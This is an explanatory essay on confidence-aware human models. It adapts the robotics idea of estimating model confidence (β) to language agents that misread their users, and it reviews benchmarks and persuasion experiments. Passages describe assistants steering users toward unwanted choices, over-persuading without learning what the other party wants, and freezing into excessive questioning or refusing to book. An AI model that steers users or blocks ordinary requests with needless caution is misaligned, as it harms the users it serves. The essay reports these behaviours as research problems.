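# Confidence-aware human models for language agents that misjudge their users

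## What it means for an assistant to have the wrong model of a person

A human model is whatever a machine uses to predict or explain what a person does. A delivery robot needs one to guess where a pedestrian will step next. A language agent is a system built on a language model that converses with a user and can take actions such as booking, buying or editing files. It needs a human model, usually called a user model, to work out what its user wants. All such models leave things out. Between 2018 and 2021, roboticists developed ways for a robot to estimate how well its human model explains the behavior of the person nearby, and to act more cautiously when the model explains little. It is an open question whether language agents could use the same idea, but a travel booking shows why it would be useful.

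A traveller asks an assistant for a flight to a city where they have a medical appointment the next day. They want to arrive rested, but the assistant's user model includes only price, duration and airline. The assistant offers a direct overnight flight that is the cheapest on the list and among the quickest, and the traveller says no. Price and duration cannot explain the refusal, so the assistant concludes that the traveller dislikes the airline. It then recommends another overnight flight, with a different carrier, as a better match.

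A human model's hypothesis set contains the goals, preferences and beliefs that the model can attribute to a person. Here, every hypothesis is some mixture of caring about price, duration and airline. "Wants to sleep in a bed the night before" is not among them, so no evidence can raise its probability, not even a passing mention of the appointment. The model is misspecified, meaning that nothing in its hypothesis set describes the person well. The second offer could also lead a tired or trusting traveller to take the flight. This is steering, which means acting or speaking in a way that moves a user's choices or beliefs in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

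Robots make the same kind of mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm carrying a cup. Its owner pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but the robot's model of what people care about does not include distance to the table. If the robot must still learn something from the push, it will learn the wrong preference.

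An assistant can misread a person's beliefs as well as their goals. Suppose the traveller cares only about price, exactly as the model allows, but has misread the arrival date and thinks the overnight flight lands after the appointment. The refusal looks the same to the assistant, but now it should point out the date and leave its search alone. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a method around this distinction in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They argued that actions that look poor may be close to the best available given what the person believes about how the world works. In their simulations, a standard method for inferring goals, which assumed the person's beliefs were accurate, learned the wrong goals from people with mistaken beliefs. It learned the right ones once it had an estimate of those beliefs.

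Language agents face the same problem in software work. In an example from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user sees an error message about a missing Python package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. An agent that follows the request literally won't fix the error.

### Learning from one refusal

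Many human models revise their guesses by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. Here is the calculation for the traveller's first refusal, using invented numbers.

| Hypothesis about the traveller | Before | Chance of refusing this flight | Product | After |
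|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about a low price | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 16% |
| Cares most about a short trip | 40% | 10% | 0.040 | 26% |
| Avoids this airline | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 58% |

The airline hypothesis started as the least likely and ends well ahead, at 58%. The arithmetic is correct, and that probability would be sensible if one of these three descriptions had to be true.

The middle column has to come from somewhere, and its usual source is the noisily rational model. People choose better options, by their own goals, more often than worse ones, but not always:

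P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the person)

Dividing this expression by its sum over all the actions open to the person gives a probability. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. If accepting the cheap flight is worth 3 points more than refusing it to someone who cares about price, then with β at 1 that person refuses about 5% of the time, the figure in the table. With β at 0 they refuse half the time, because value no longer affects the choice. With β at 10 they refuse about once in ten trillion times.

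β therefore also controls how much the assistant learns. Near zero, all three hypotheses give the refusal the same probability and the assistant ends up believing what it believed before. At a very high β a single refusal all but eliminates the price hypothesis. The figure means nothing on its own, though, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. Bobu and colleagues hold the overall size of the preference weights fixed for this reason.

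β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient, which wrongly implies that a person who keeps turning down cheap, quick flights is behaving rather irrationally. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead interprets β as model confidence, which is estimated from behaviour and indicates how strongly to trust the human model's predictions at the moment. Under this interpretation, a low β means that the model is predicting the person poorly, rather than that the person is irrational.

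The formula is still the standard description of human choice in much of machine learning, including the training of language models on people's preferences between outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points to a weakness in that training. Developers normally fix β in advance, which amounts to treating every departure from the model as random noise of the same strength. But the traveller's refusals are not random, because they have one cause that will produce the same answer every time an overnight flight comes up.

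Conversation adds another difficulty because the formula's results depend on what counts as a separate option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a case in which several paraphrases of one reply compete with a single reply that differs in substance. Treating each paraphrase as a separate option gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the other reply 9%, which is the split that ten equally good wordings against one would produce. This is less of a problem for a robot watching someone walk, because its options can be listed as directions of travel. But a user can decline a flight in many ways, and if a user model applies the formula to raw wording, the probability of a reply will depend partly on how many ways it can be phrased. The obvious fix is to group replies by meaning, but someone then has to decide which replies mean the same thing.

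### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

Now the traveller refuses the second overnight flight as well. It was cheap, quick and not with the suspect airline, so a refusal was unlikely under every hypothesis: 5% if the traveller cares about price, 10% if about duration, and 10% if about avoiding the first airline. Applying Bayes' rule again raises the probability of the airline hypothesis from 58% to 63%, only because the refusal was even less likely under the price hypothesis. The assistant should worry that the refusal had only about a 9% chance averaged over all three hypotheses, but the updated probabilities don't show this because Bayes' rule divides by that average.

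One 9% event proves little, since people do surprising things, but it bears on whether any of the assistant's hypotheses is correct, which the percentages in the table don't show. When an assistant is unsure whether its user cares more about price or duration, and one of those is right, the uncertainty is ordinary and further choices should resolve it. If the user cares about sleep instead, neither hypothesis is right, and the assistant may not look uncertain. Bobu and colleagues point out that even robots that carefully track their uncertainty about a person's objectives treat each human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

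Statisticians define this distinction precisely. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified if no setting does. A poor starting guess loses its influence as data accumulate, but misspecification generally persists however much data arrives. Under standard conditions, the probabilities gather around whichever wrong hypothesis is closest to the truth, which can still be far from it. Closeness here is measured by how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

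An agent can become almost certain of a hypothesis that is plainly wrong. Yang and Zhu (2018) studied this problem in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* because Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology kept assigning suspiciously high probabilities to particular family trees of species. In their simplest case, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses considered are that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. These are equally wrong and start at even odds. After 1,000 tosses, one of them has a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets.

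Each additional head in the surplus of heads over tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, so just 506 heads and 494 tails are enough to push its probability above 99%. More tosses make the problem worse because the surplus tends to move further from zero. After a million tosses, fewer than 1% of datasets leave any real doubt about which hypothesis to favour. Yet a direct check against the data would rule out the favoured hypothesis. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, usually within 15 or so either way, and 506 is about six times that far from 600.

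The coin is an extreme case, since a user model's hypotheses will seldom be equally wrong. When one is less wrong, the evidence eventually favors it. But when Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with a slightly better one, 42%, the worse hypothesis still received more than 99% of the probability in about 15% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. The effect depends on the hypotheses erring in opposite directions, and it disappeared when both were too low.

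Strong support for a hypothesis is always relative to the alternatives. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* contains a formula that illustrates this. Suppose one hypothesis is that a patient recovers one time in a hundred, and its rival is that recovery is rarer still. If a hundred patients in a row recover, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by 101 to 1, even though that result is extremely unlikely under either.

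Nobody is going to build a perfect human model, but an agent does not necessarily need one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies fairly mild conditions under which the error in what a machine infers about a person's goals grows at most in proportion to the error in its human model. A user model that slightly misjudges how much an hour of travel is worth to someone may do little harm, but one that cannot represent the main reason behind the user's choices is a more serious problem.

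An assistant can't always detect that its model of a person is wrong. The airline hypothesis explained the first refusal very well, at 90%, so an assistant that checked its fit at that point would have found no problem. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of their approach, because a wrong hypothesis can explain a single input, and only more input, of different kinds, will expose it. Adding hypotheses until the set includes the right one does not fully solve the problem. Bobu (2020) notes in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* that a more expressive model might always contain some hypothesis that fits whatever the person has just done.

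### The cost of guarding against everything

An assistant could avoid these errors by never trusting its user model, but that kind of caution can lead to what Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a safe path usually exists.

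*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that, given enough pedestrians, a robot's planner would freeze even with a perfect forecast of every pedestrian's path, because it treats those paths as settled and looks for a gap between them. Excessive uncertainty is therefore not the main cause of freezing, although forecasts that keep spreading do soon cover the whole floor. Real pedestrians adjust to one another and make room. Over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best of the planners that allowed for it.

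Wide forecasts can still make a robot too cautious. Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the robot's ability to get anything done. If a forecast gives some probability to nearly every position, a robot that must avoid all risk of collision may have hardly anywhere to go, so they let theirs accept plans with up to a 1% chance of collision. When they kept β fixed at 0.05, so that the robot relied very little on its human model, it made large detours around a walking person.

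The travel assistant can freeze too. It might ask about sleep, meals, layovers, seats and airports before every search, or decline to book until the traveller has confirmed each assumption. It would then never push the wrong flight, but the traveller would soon book elsewhere. Trautman's result suggests that the assistant need not choose between freezing and pushing the wrong flight, because a user, like a pedestrian, responds to what it does. If the assistant mentions that it is now avoiding the first airline, the traveller can reply that the airline is fine and that they need a night's sleep before seeing a doctor. This correction takes one sentence, provided that the traveller notices the mistake and the assistant has a place to record the answer.

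## How language agents misread users and what they do afterwards

The traveller's one-sentence correction is useful only if the assistant acts on it, and language agents often fail to act on what users tell them. To decide what a safeguard should catch, it helps to ask separately how often agents misread their users, whether they notice, and whether they recover once they have the evidence. Estimating model confidence, as the robots do, mainly helps an agent notice its mistake, and would do little for one that is told about the mistake and carries on anyway.

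Most experiments on misreading have recorded only the agent's errors, not how confident it was. An agent that misreads a user may have been making a tentative guess, so an error alone doesn't show overconfidence.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Much of the recent evidence builds on an experiment by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026, first posted in May 2025), *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models normally receive as one complete instruction and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user, itself a language model, revealed at most one piece per message. In one example from the 2025 version, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The user starts by asking how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. If the melting comes up last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to change its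 answer to five.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted about 100 instructions per task, ten times in each format, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for calling tools, the task closest to booking a flight, fell from 97.8% to 36.3%. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording that came with splitting the instructions was not the cause of the drop.

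From the ten repetitions, the researchers calculated a model's aptitude, which is its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability, which is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction ended about 50 points apart. So the models could usually do the task, but whether they succeeded depended heavily on chance differences between conversations.

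Laban and colleagues traced much of this to early guessing. The models tended to answer in full before they had the necessary details, fill the gaps with assumptions, and base later answers on earlier ones. Warning them that the request would probably be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%.

These models failed to recover from their first guess even though they had been told every requirement explicitly by the end, unlike the travel assistant, whose hypothesis set left out sleep. The experiment did not measure their confidence in that guess, so it is evidence of error and poor recovery, but not of overconfidence.

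The models are also old now. They were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google, three Llama models from Meta, and OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command A. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models on the four tasks that have right or wrong answers and found drops at least as large as GPT-4o-mini's.

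| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 49% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 95% | 61% | 82% |

In the remedy shown in the last column, a second model, the mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant answers instead. Another model wrote the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. Using the mediator recovered about 60% of the lost performance.

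Liu and colleagues think that the drop comes from a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They split success into two parts:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

A model's chance of success is a sum over everything the user might want. Suppose a model identifies what the user wants 60% of the time and can then carry it out 95% of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it succeeds 57% of the time, and perfect execution would add only three points. The other 40 points depend on reading the user correctly. Some researchers argue that when a request is incomplete, a model falls back on what an average user would want. This is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones.

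Liu and colleagues also blame the simulated users, who are unusually passive. When the assistant guesses wrong, the user doesn't object and just supplies the next detail, which the assistant can take as approval. Most real travellers would object. The criticism is fair, but Liu and colleagues did not run the test with users who object, so they have not shown how much of the drop is due to passivity. Laban and colleagues had tried something similar, ending one variant with a message that told the assistant its earlier answers were wrong and restated every requirement. Scores improved but stayed below those for a complete instruction.

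The mediator's success doesn't settle the disagreement. One of its rules was to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. That would help equally whether the assistant had misjudged the user's intent or, as Laban and colleagues believe, models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. Forgetting seems to be a smaller part of the problem, since a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only three points. Liu and colleagues describe models as confidently answering the wrong question, but they measured accuracy and consistency, not confidence.

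### Users who change their minds

Real users also revise their requests, so an assistant that understood them correctly earlier may be wrong now. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* by working backwards from tasks with known answers. They invented earlier versions of the request that the user would later revise, and earlier tasks that led up to the final one. In their example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might mention that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table.

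Each conversation in the main experiment contained six changes: two new details, two revisions and two switches to a different task. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths problems, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Some of the other eight models lost less accuracy on software repairs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro dropping only two points and DeepSeek-V3.2 none. Three models scored zero on these repairs, but their scores are weak evidence of how well they understood the user, since at least one of them, GPT-5.1, kept running out of permitted tool calls.

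Newer models may be handling late details better. When the only changes were two late details, GPT-5.5 still solved 96% of the maths problems, although its web research score dropped from 65% to 46%. Comparing the experiments is risky, however. GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on maths in Liu and colleagues' test but only 16 in this one, even though this one added revisions and changes of task. One possible reason is that these simulated users announced their changes with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which help the assistant much more than a traveller just saying no to a flight.

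To check directly whether a model could identify what the user wanted, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn in the maths conversations. Its answer was right at least 96% of the time after new details or revisions, but 89% of the time after one change of task and 82% after two. Outright misreading was therefore uncommon when users stated their wishes plainly, and more common when the model had to drop one goal and keep the details that still applied to the next.

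In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's wishes at every turn. On database queries where the task changed, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when it received the whole request at once. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that once a model knows the intent, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its answer, but here it apparently did. A check on the user model would miss this kind of failure because the user model is correct.

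An agent can also correct a misreading because the user objects. Linguists call sorting out misunderstandings in conversation "repair". Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied repair in conversations about maths questions, some of them unsolvable. They looked at whether models began a repair and how they responded when the user did. Some models resisted appropriate corrections almost completely, while others gave way so readily that a user could easily manipulate them. The models' behaviour also became harder to predict once a conversation went beyond one turn.

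Changing an answer when a user objects is a poor sign that a model has recovered from an error, since a model that gives in to every objection will also abandon correct answers. The same problem arises outside maths. The traveller is nearly always right about wanting a night's sleep but may be wrong about when the flight lands. If the assistant treats both corrections as instructions, it will book for the wrong date when the traveller is mistaken about the flight.

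### Users who are mistaken

In a study by Ruan and colleagues, software engineers examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged that 47 began with an instruction that was incomplete, incorrect or both. Following the instruction literally would not have finished the job in any of those 47, but the agents followed it literally in 22. In 16 they asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem, and in 9 they recognised the gap and acted on it.

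That is a low rate of noticing, about 19%, so asking a question doesn't mean an agent has noticed anything. For example, an agent could ask which version of a Python package to reinstall when the package was never missing. The 47% is less informative about ordinary use because Ruan and colleagues sampled only conversations with more than eight turns, which probably left out many simple requests that went smoothly.

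Their benchmark, BASIS, tests the same ability in 390 constructed scenarios. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, thinking it works like a stock concentrate. InternLM suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 explained that the paste should not be added that way. A judge model scores each response against a checklist, with separate scores for identifying the user's belief and for solving the problem.

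When asked directly about users' beliefs in the software scenarios, GPT-5.6-Sol met 57% of the checklist for those beliefs. When simply asked to help, it gave solutions that met only 24% of the solution checklist, so it could often describe a user's mistake without taking it into account. Asking it to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer raised the solution score to 39%. Prompting it to reason step by step in general was less useful. Across all four subject areas, its solutions averaged 26% with that kind of prompt and 37% with the one about the user.

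The same prompt raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on the software scenarios from 20% to 28% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 49% to 53%, but it lowered Claude's score on scenarios about personal preferences from 32% to 27%. More evidence about the user helped much more. With ten turns of earlier interaction, all three models scored between 62% and 68% on the software scenarios. These results come from an October 2026 revision of the paper and do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which were already available.

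Ruan and colleagues also deliberately gave language models the wrong user model by attaching descriptions of one user's beliefs and background to another user's request. Average solution quality fell below the no-description baseline for every model they tested this way. This is some support for the idea that an agent should rely less on a user model that fits poorly.

Large models do better on simpler tests of belief-reading. In a false-belief story, an object moves while a character is away, and the reader has to say where the character will look for it. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave such stories to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. On average, the models answered 77% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 98% for people. When the character's belief was accurate, the models scored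 89% and people scored 99%, so part of the gap is ordinary trouble following the story.

Model size had a large effect that the average does not show. Of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, only two scored below the human average on false beliefs. *CogBattery* included no closed models such as GPT or Claude, but there is little reason to expect the strongest of them to struggle with a false-belief question about a moved object. BASIS suggests that models find it harder to use what they can infer about a user when the user has asked for something else.

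### Acting on a reading without checking it

*CogBattery* measures overconfidence by having models and people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The models were right 66% of the time but gave an average confidence of 86%, overstating their accuracy by about 20 points. People were right 72% of the time and gave an average confidence of 79%, an overstatement of 7 points.

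The models' confidence was also less useful than people's for telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish right from wrong answers no better than chance. The models averaged 0.573 and people 0.714. The gap was much smaller for the nine largest models, but this estimate is rough because there were so few of them.

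Hou and colleagues, however, asked about facts, not about the user. A model might be overconfident about trivia but suitably cautious about what a traveller wants, or the reverse, so a builder can't use self-reported confidence on quiz questions to infer whether a model is overconfident about its users.

Persuasion experiments come closer, because they show whether a model finds out what someone thinks before acting on it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target is a simple program with fixed values that lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Telling it the right two facts wins the game, but telling it everything makes it choose a different proposal. The persuader can see what the target knows and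 values in one version of the game, but has to ask in the other.

The 124 human participants won 29% of the games with hidden beliefs, significantly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the beliefs were visible, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. A follow-up by the same team, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), found the same pattern in o3, a later OpenAI model that is now also old. o3 won 65% of the games with visible beliefs and 6% of those with hidden ones. In the games with hidden beliefs, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

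Overconfidence could explain why o3 revealed facts before learning which ones mattered. Moore and colleagues point out that o3 might also have planned poorly, lost track of what it had learned, or struggled with a target that never volunteered anything. They did not measure how confident o3 was in its picture of the target.

The results changed when people replaced the program as the target. With participants who played a role with assigned values, o3 won 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be chance. o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what participants knew or valued. Participants may have helped it by mentioning what they wanted without being asked. They almost never made a worse choice, by their assigned values, than the program would have made with the same information. When participants argued from their own opinions instead,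 o3 won 43% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 37%.

An agent that learns from its user's choices may mistake the effect of its own persuasion for confirmation that it understood the user. If the traveller accepts the second overnight flight because the assistant made a good case for it, the assistant may count the booking as evidence that it was right about the airline.

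## How a robot estimates whether its model of a person still fits

A robot can test its model of a person at every step the person takes, because the model assigns each possible step a probability. Fisac and colleagues turned this test into a running estimate of β. Their main example is a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the drone has to forecast where the person will be and can't count on dodging at the last moment.

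The drone's human model assumes that the person is heading for a known spot by the shortest route. The value of each possible step is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance left afterwards. If the spot is three metres away, a one-metre step straight towards it is worth −3, a step to either side about −4.2 and a step backwards −5. The noisily rational formula converts these values into probabilities. In a simplified case where the person can step only in those four directions, a β of 10 gives a more than 99.99% chance of a step towards the spot. A β of 0.05 gives a 26% chance of a step forwards, 25% to each side and 24% backwards.

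The difference grows as the drone forecasts further ahead, because it applies the formula again from every position the person might have reached. With a β of 10, the drone predicts that the person will almost certainly be at the goal after three steps. With a β of 0.05, it gives that outcome a probability of about 2% and spreads the remaining probability over the floor around the starting point.

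The drone needs a wide forecast whenever its model fits badly, whatever the reason. The person may be walking around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. Fisac and colleagues also give the example of a bee coming into the room. The drone doesn't have to identify the spill or the bee to detect that the person's steps were unlikely under its model. Because the model's fit can change in the middle of a walk, the drone has to keep estimating β.

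### Updating β after each observation

The drone considers about ten values of β, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and gives each a weight that represents how probable it is. After every observed action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight on β = P(action | β) × old weight on β ÷ total of these products over all values of β

The travel assistant used the same rule to compare price, duration and airline, but here the hypotheses are values of β. Ten values make a coarse scale, but the update has to be extremely fast, and Fisac and colleagues found that ten were enough for a significant improvement over a single fixed value.

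In an invented example of this update, the travel assistant's user model rates the next flight as a good match. It therefore values the traveller's possible replies at 0 for accepting, −1 for asking for more detail, −2 for asking for changes and −3 for rejecting. The assistant considers β values of 0.1, 1 and 5 and starts with a third of the weight on each. The last two columns average the predictions across these β values, using the weights before and after the traveller rejects the flight.

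| Reply | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Average before | Average after one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 29% | 64% | 99% | 64% | 33% |
| Ask for detail | 26% | 24% | 0.7% | 17% | 26% |
| Ask for changes | 24% | 9% | 0.005% | 11% | 22% |
| Reject | 21% | 3% | 0.00003% | 8% | 19% |

After the rejection, the assistant multiplies each starting weight by the figure in the bottom row. After rescaling, β = 0.1 has 87% of the weight, β = 1 has 13% and β = 5 has almost none. For another flight that its user model rates just as highly, the assistant now predicts a 33% chance of acceptance instead of 64%. It also gives every other reply a higher probability, but the update doesn't show why the traveller said no.

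Confidence falls faster than it rises. An acceptance is weak evidence because it is fairly likely at any β, and only about 3.4 times as likely at β = 5 as at β = 0.1. A rejection is much stronger evidence because it is about 700,000 times as likely at β = 0.1 as at β = 5.

These ratios depend heavily on the values in the model. If a builder had valued a rejection at −1 instead of −3, a single rejection would have left only 55% of the weight on β = 0.1 and cut the chance of acceptance from 60% to 40%. The drone's values are distances, which it can measure, but nobody can measure how much worse it is to reject a well-matched flight than to ask for a different seat. An assistant's estimate of β would therefore rest partly on its builder's guesses.

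### Letting old evidence fade

The update as described weights old observations as heavily as the latest one. This is a problem if the model fitted well until recently. For example, a traveller who has accepted short daytime flights all year may now have a medical appointment to get to, and the earlier acceptances are weak evidence of how well the model fits now.

Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as something that can change. Between observations, the drone moves its weights slightly back towards equality, which gradually reduces the influence of older evidence. Nakamura and Bansal (2022) write out a version of this step in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*:

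weight before the next observation = (1 − ε) × current weight + ε × starting weight

The machine gives past evidence full weight when ε is 0 and starts afresh each time when ε is 1. The next table applies an ε of 0.2 to the travel example and lists the predicted chance of acceptance right after the earlier replies and then right after a rejection.

| Replies before the rejection | No fading | Fading, ε = 0.2 |
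|---|---|---|
| None | 64%, then 33% | 64%, then 33% |
| Three acceptances | 91%, then 51% | 88%, then 39% |
| Ten acceptances | 99%, then 64% | 93%, then 37% |

Without fading, the assistant adjusts slowly when a traveller who has accepted ten flights starts rejecting them. One rejection only brings the prediction back to its starting value of 64%, and four in a row would still leave it at about 50%. With fading, the assistant reacts to the first rejection almost as strongly as it would with a new user.

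Fading also lets confidence recover. Without fading, one rejected flight from a new user lowers the weight on β = 5 so much that the user would have to accept 27 flights in a row before it caught up with the weight on β = 1. With ε = 0.2, every value of β enters each update with at least a fifteenth of the total weight, so any of them can regain weight.

The drawback is that the assistant never becomes very sure of anyone. With ε at 0.2, the predicted chance of acceptance levels off at about 93% however many flights the traveller takes, and one odd reply can undo most of that confidence. A drone can forget old evidence quickly because new evidence keeps arriving. The motion-capture system that Fisac and colleagues used recorded a walker's position about 235 times a second. A travel assistant might get only five replies in a conversation, so if it discounts the early ones, it has very little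 evidence left.

A robot can also forget all at once, at a natural break. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) have the robot make its weights for a person equal again when that person leaves one destination for another. An assistant could similarly reset its weights when the user moves on to a new task, but it would have to notice the change.

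### Inferring the goal at the same time

So far the person's goal has been known, but more often the drone has only a list of possible goals. Fisac and colleagues then give a weight to every pairing of a goal with a value of β. When someone walks straight to the door, the weight moves towards "door, high β". When someone heads for a spot that isn't on the list, their steps are unlikely under every listed goal at high β, so the weight shifts towards the low-β version of each goal and the forecast widens.

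Joint inference of this kind would have changed what the travel assistant learned from the traveller's two refusals of overnight flights. Suppose the assistant has two versions of each hypothesis. One sets β to 1, which gives the same chances of refusal as before, and the other sets β to 0.1. The assistant splits each hypothesis's starting probability equally between the two versions.

| | Start | After two refusals, β fixed at 1 | After two refusals, β inferred |
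|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about a low price | 50% | about 9% | 44% |
| Cares most about a short trip | 40% | about 28% | 40% |
| Avoids the first airline | 10% | 63% | 16% |

When the assistant infers β, it puts 93% of the probability on the versions with β at 0.1, and the relative probabilities of the three explanations barely change from where they started. The assistant has concluded that its model explains this traveller badly, so it learns little from the refusals about which part of the model is right.

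The assistant's next prediction is still poor. A low β describes someone whose replies are close to random, so the assistant gives a third overnight flight a 59% chance of acceptance, although this traveller will refuse every one. If the flight suits the traveller according to the model, no β of zero or more can make refusal more likely than acceptance. Estimating β makes a bad forecast less certain but doesn't correct it, and finding what the model lacks takes other methods. Fisac and colleagues suggest treating a fall in β as a signal to re-estimate the rest of the model.

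Keeping a weight for every pairing takes a lot of computation when the model has many parts. It takes less to keep one best estimate of everything else and use that estimate to update only β. The drone handles walking speed this way, using a running average of recent measurements as its estimate.

### From a forecast to a flight path

To forecast one moment ahead, the drone considers every position the person could be in and every step they could take from there:

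P(next position) = Σ P(next position | position, step) × P(step | position, β) × P(position)

Repeating the calculation gives a probability map for each later moment. The drone averages these maps across the values of β, using its weight on each value, and then looks for a path through the averaged maps.

A collision here means that the drone is inside a 0.3-metre square centred on the person, at any height. Drones drift from their planned paths, so the planner uses FaSTrack, an existing method that calculates in advance the farthest the drone could stray, given limits on disturbances such as wind. The planner enlarges the square by that margin. For each point on a path, it adds up the probabilities of the person's possible positions that would put the drone inside the enlarged square, and it rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%. The planner builds paths point by point, so rejecting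 a point also rules out every path that would have continued from it.

The 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues use the risk at the riskiest moment as their estimate for the entire path, and they acknowledge that this can underestimate the total. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. They defend the estimate by arguing that the drone replans continually, so it never has to finish a path that has started to look dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a drone in flight but would be weaker for an assistant about to buy a non-refundable ticket.

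### The test with sixteen walkers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, for a total of 48 trajectories. They simulated the drone's flight while replaying each recording, so the walkers could not react to the drone. In one setting, the floor was clear and the drone's model included the person's goal. In another, the person had to avoid a coffee spill that the model left out. In the third, the person walked in a triangle, visiting two goals that were in the model and then returning to the start, which the model did not include as a goal.

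For each recording, the researchers measured how close three drones came to the person and how long each took to reach its destination. One drone estimated β as it flew, while the other two kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unseen spill | Estimating β kept the drone further away than either fixed value | Estimating β was faster than either fixed value |
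| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Estimating β was several seconds faster |

The method did best in the spill scenario. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance from people, and it still arrived first. It even stayed further from them than the cautious drone, whose β was fixed at 0.05.

Fisac and colleagues do not explain this. The 1% rule may be partly responsible, because a very wide forecast gives any one spot a low probability. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66 by 3.66 metre room, the chance of finding them in a particular 0.3-metre square would be 0.7%, which is under the limit, at least before the planner adds its margin. A planner that limits the probability of one specific bad outcome may therefore take more risks as its forecast spreads, which is the opposite of what lowering β is meant to achieve.

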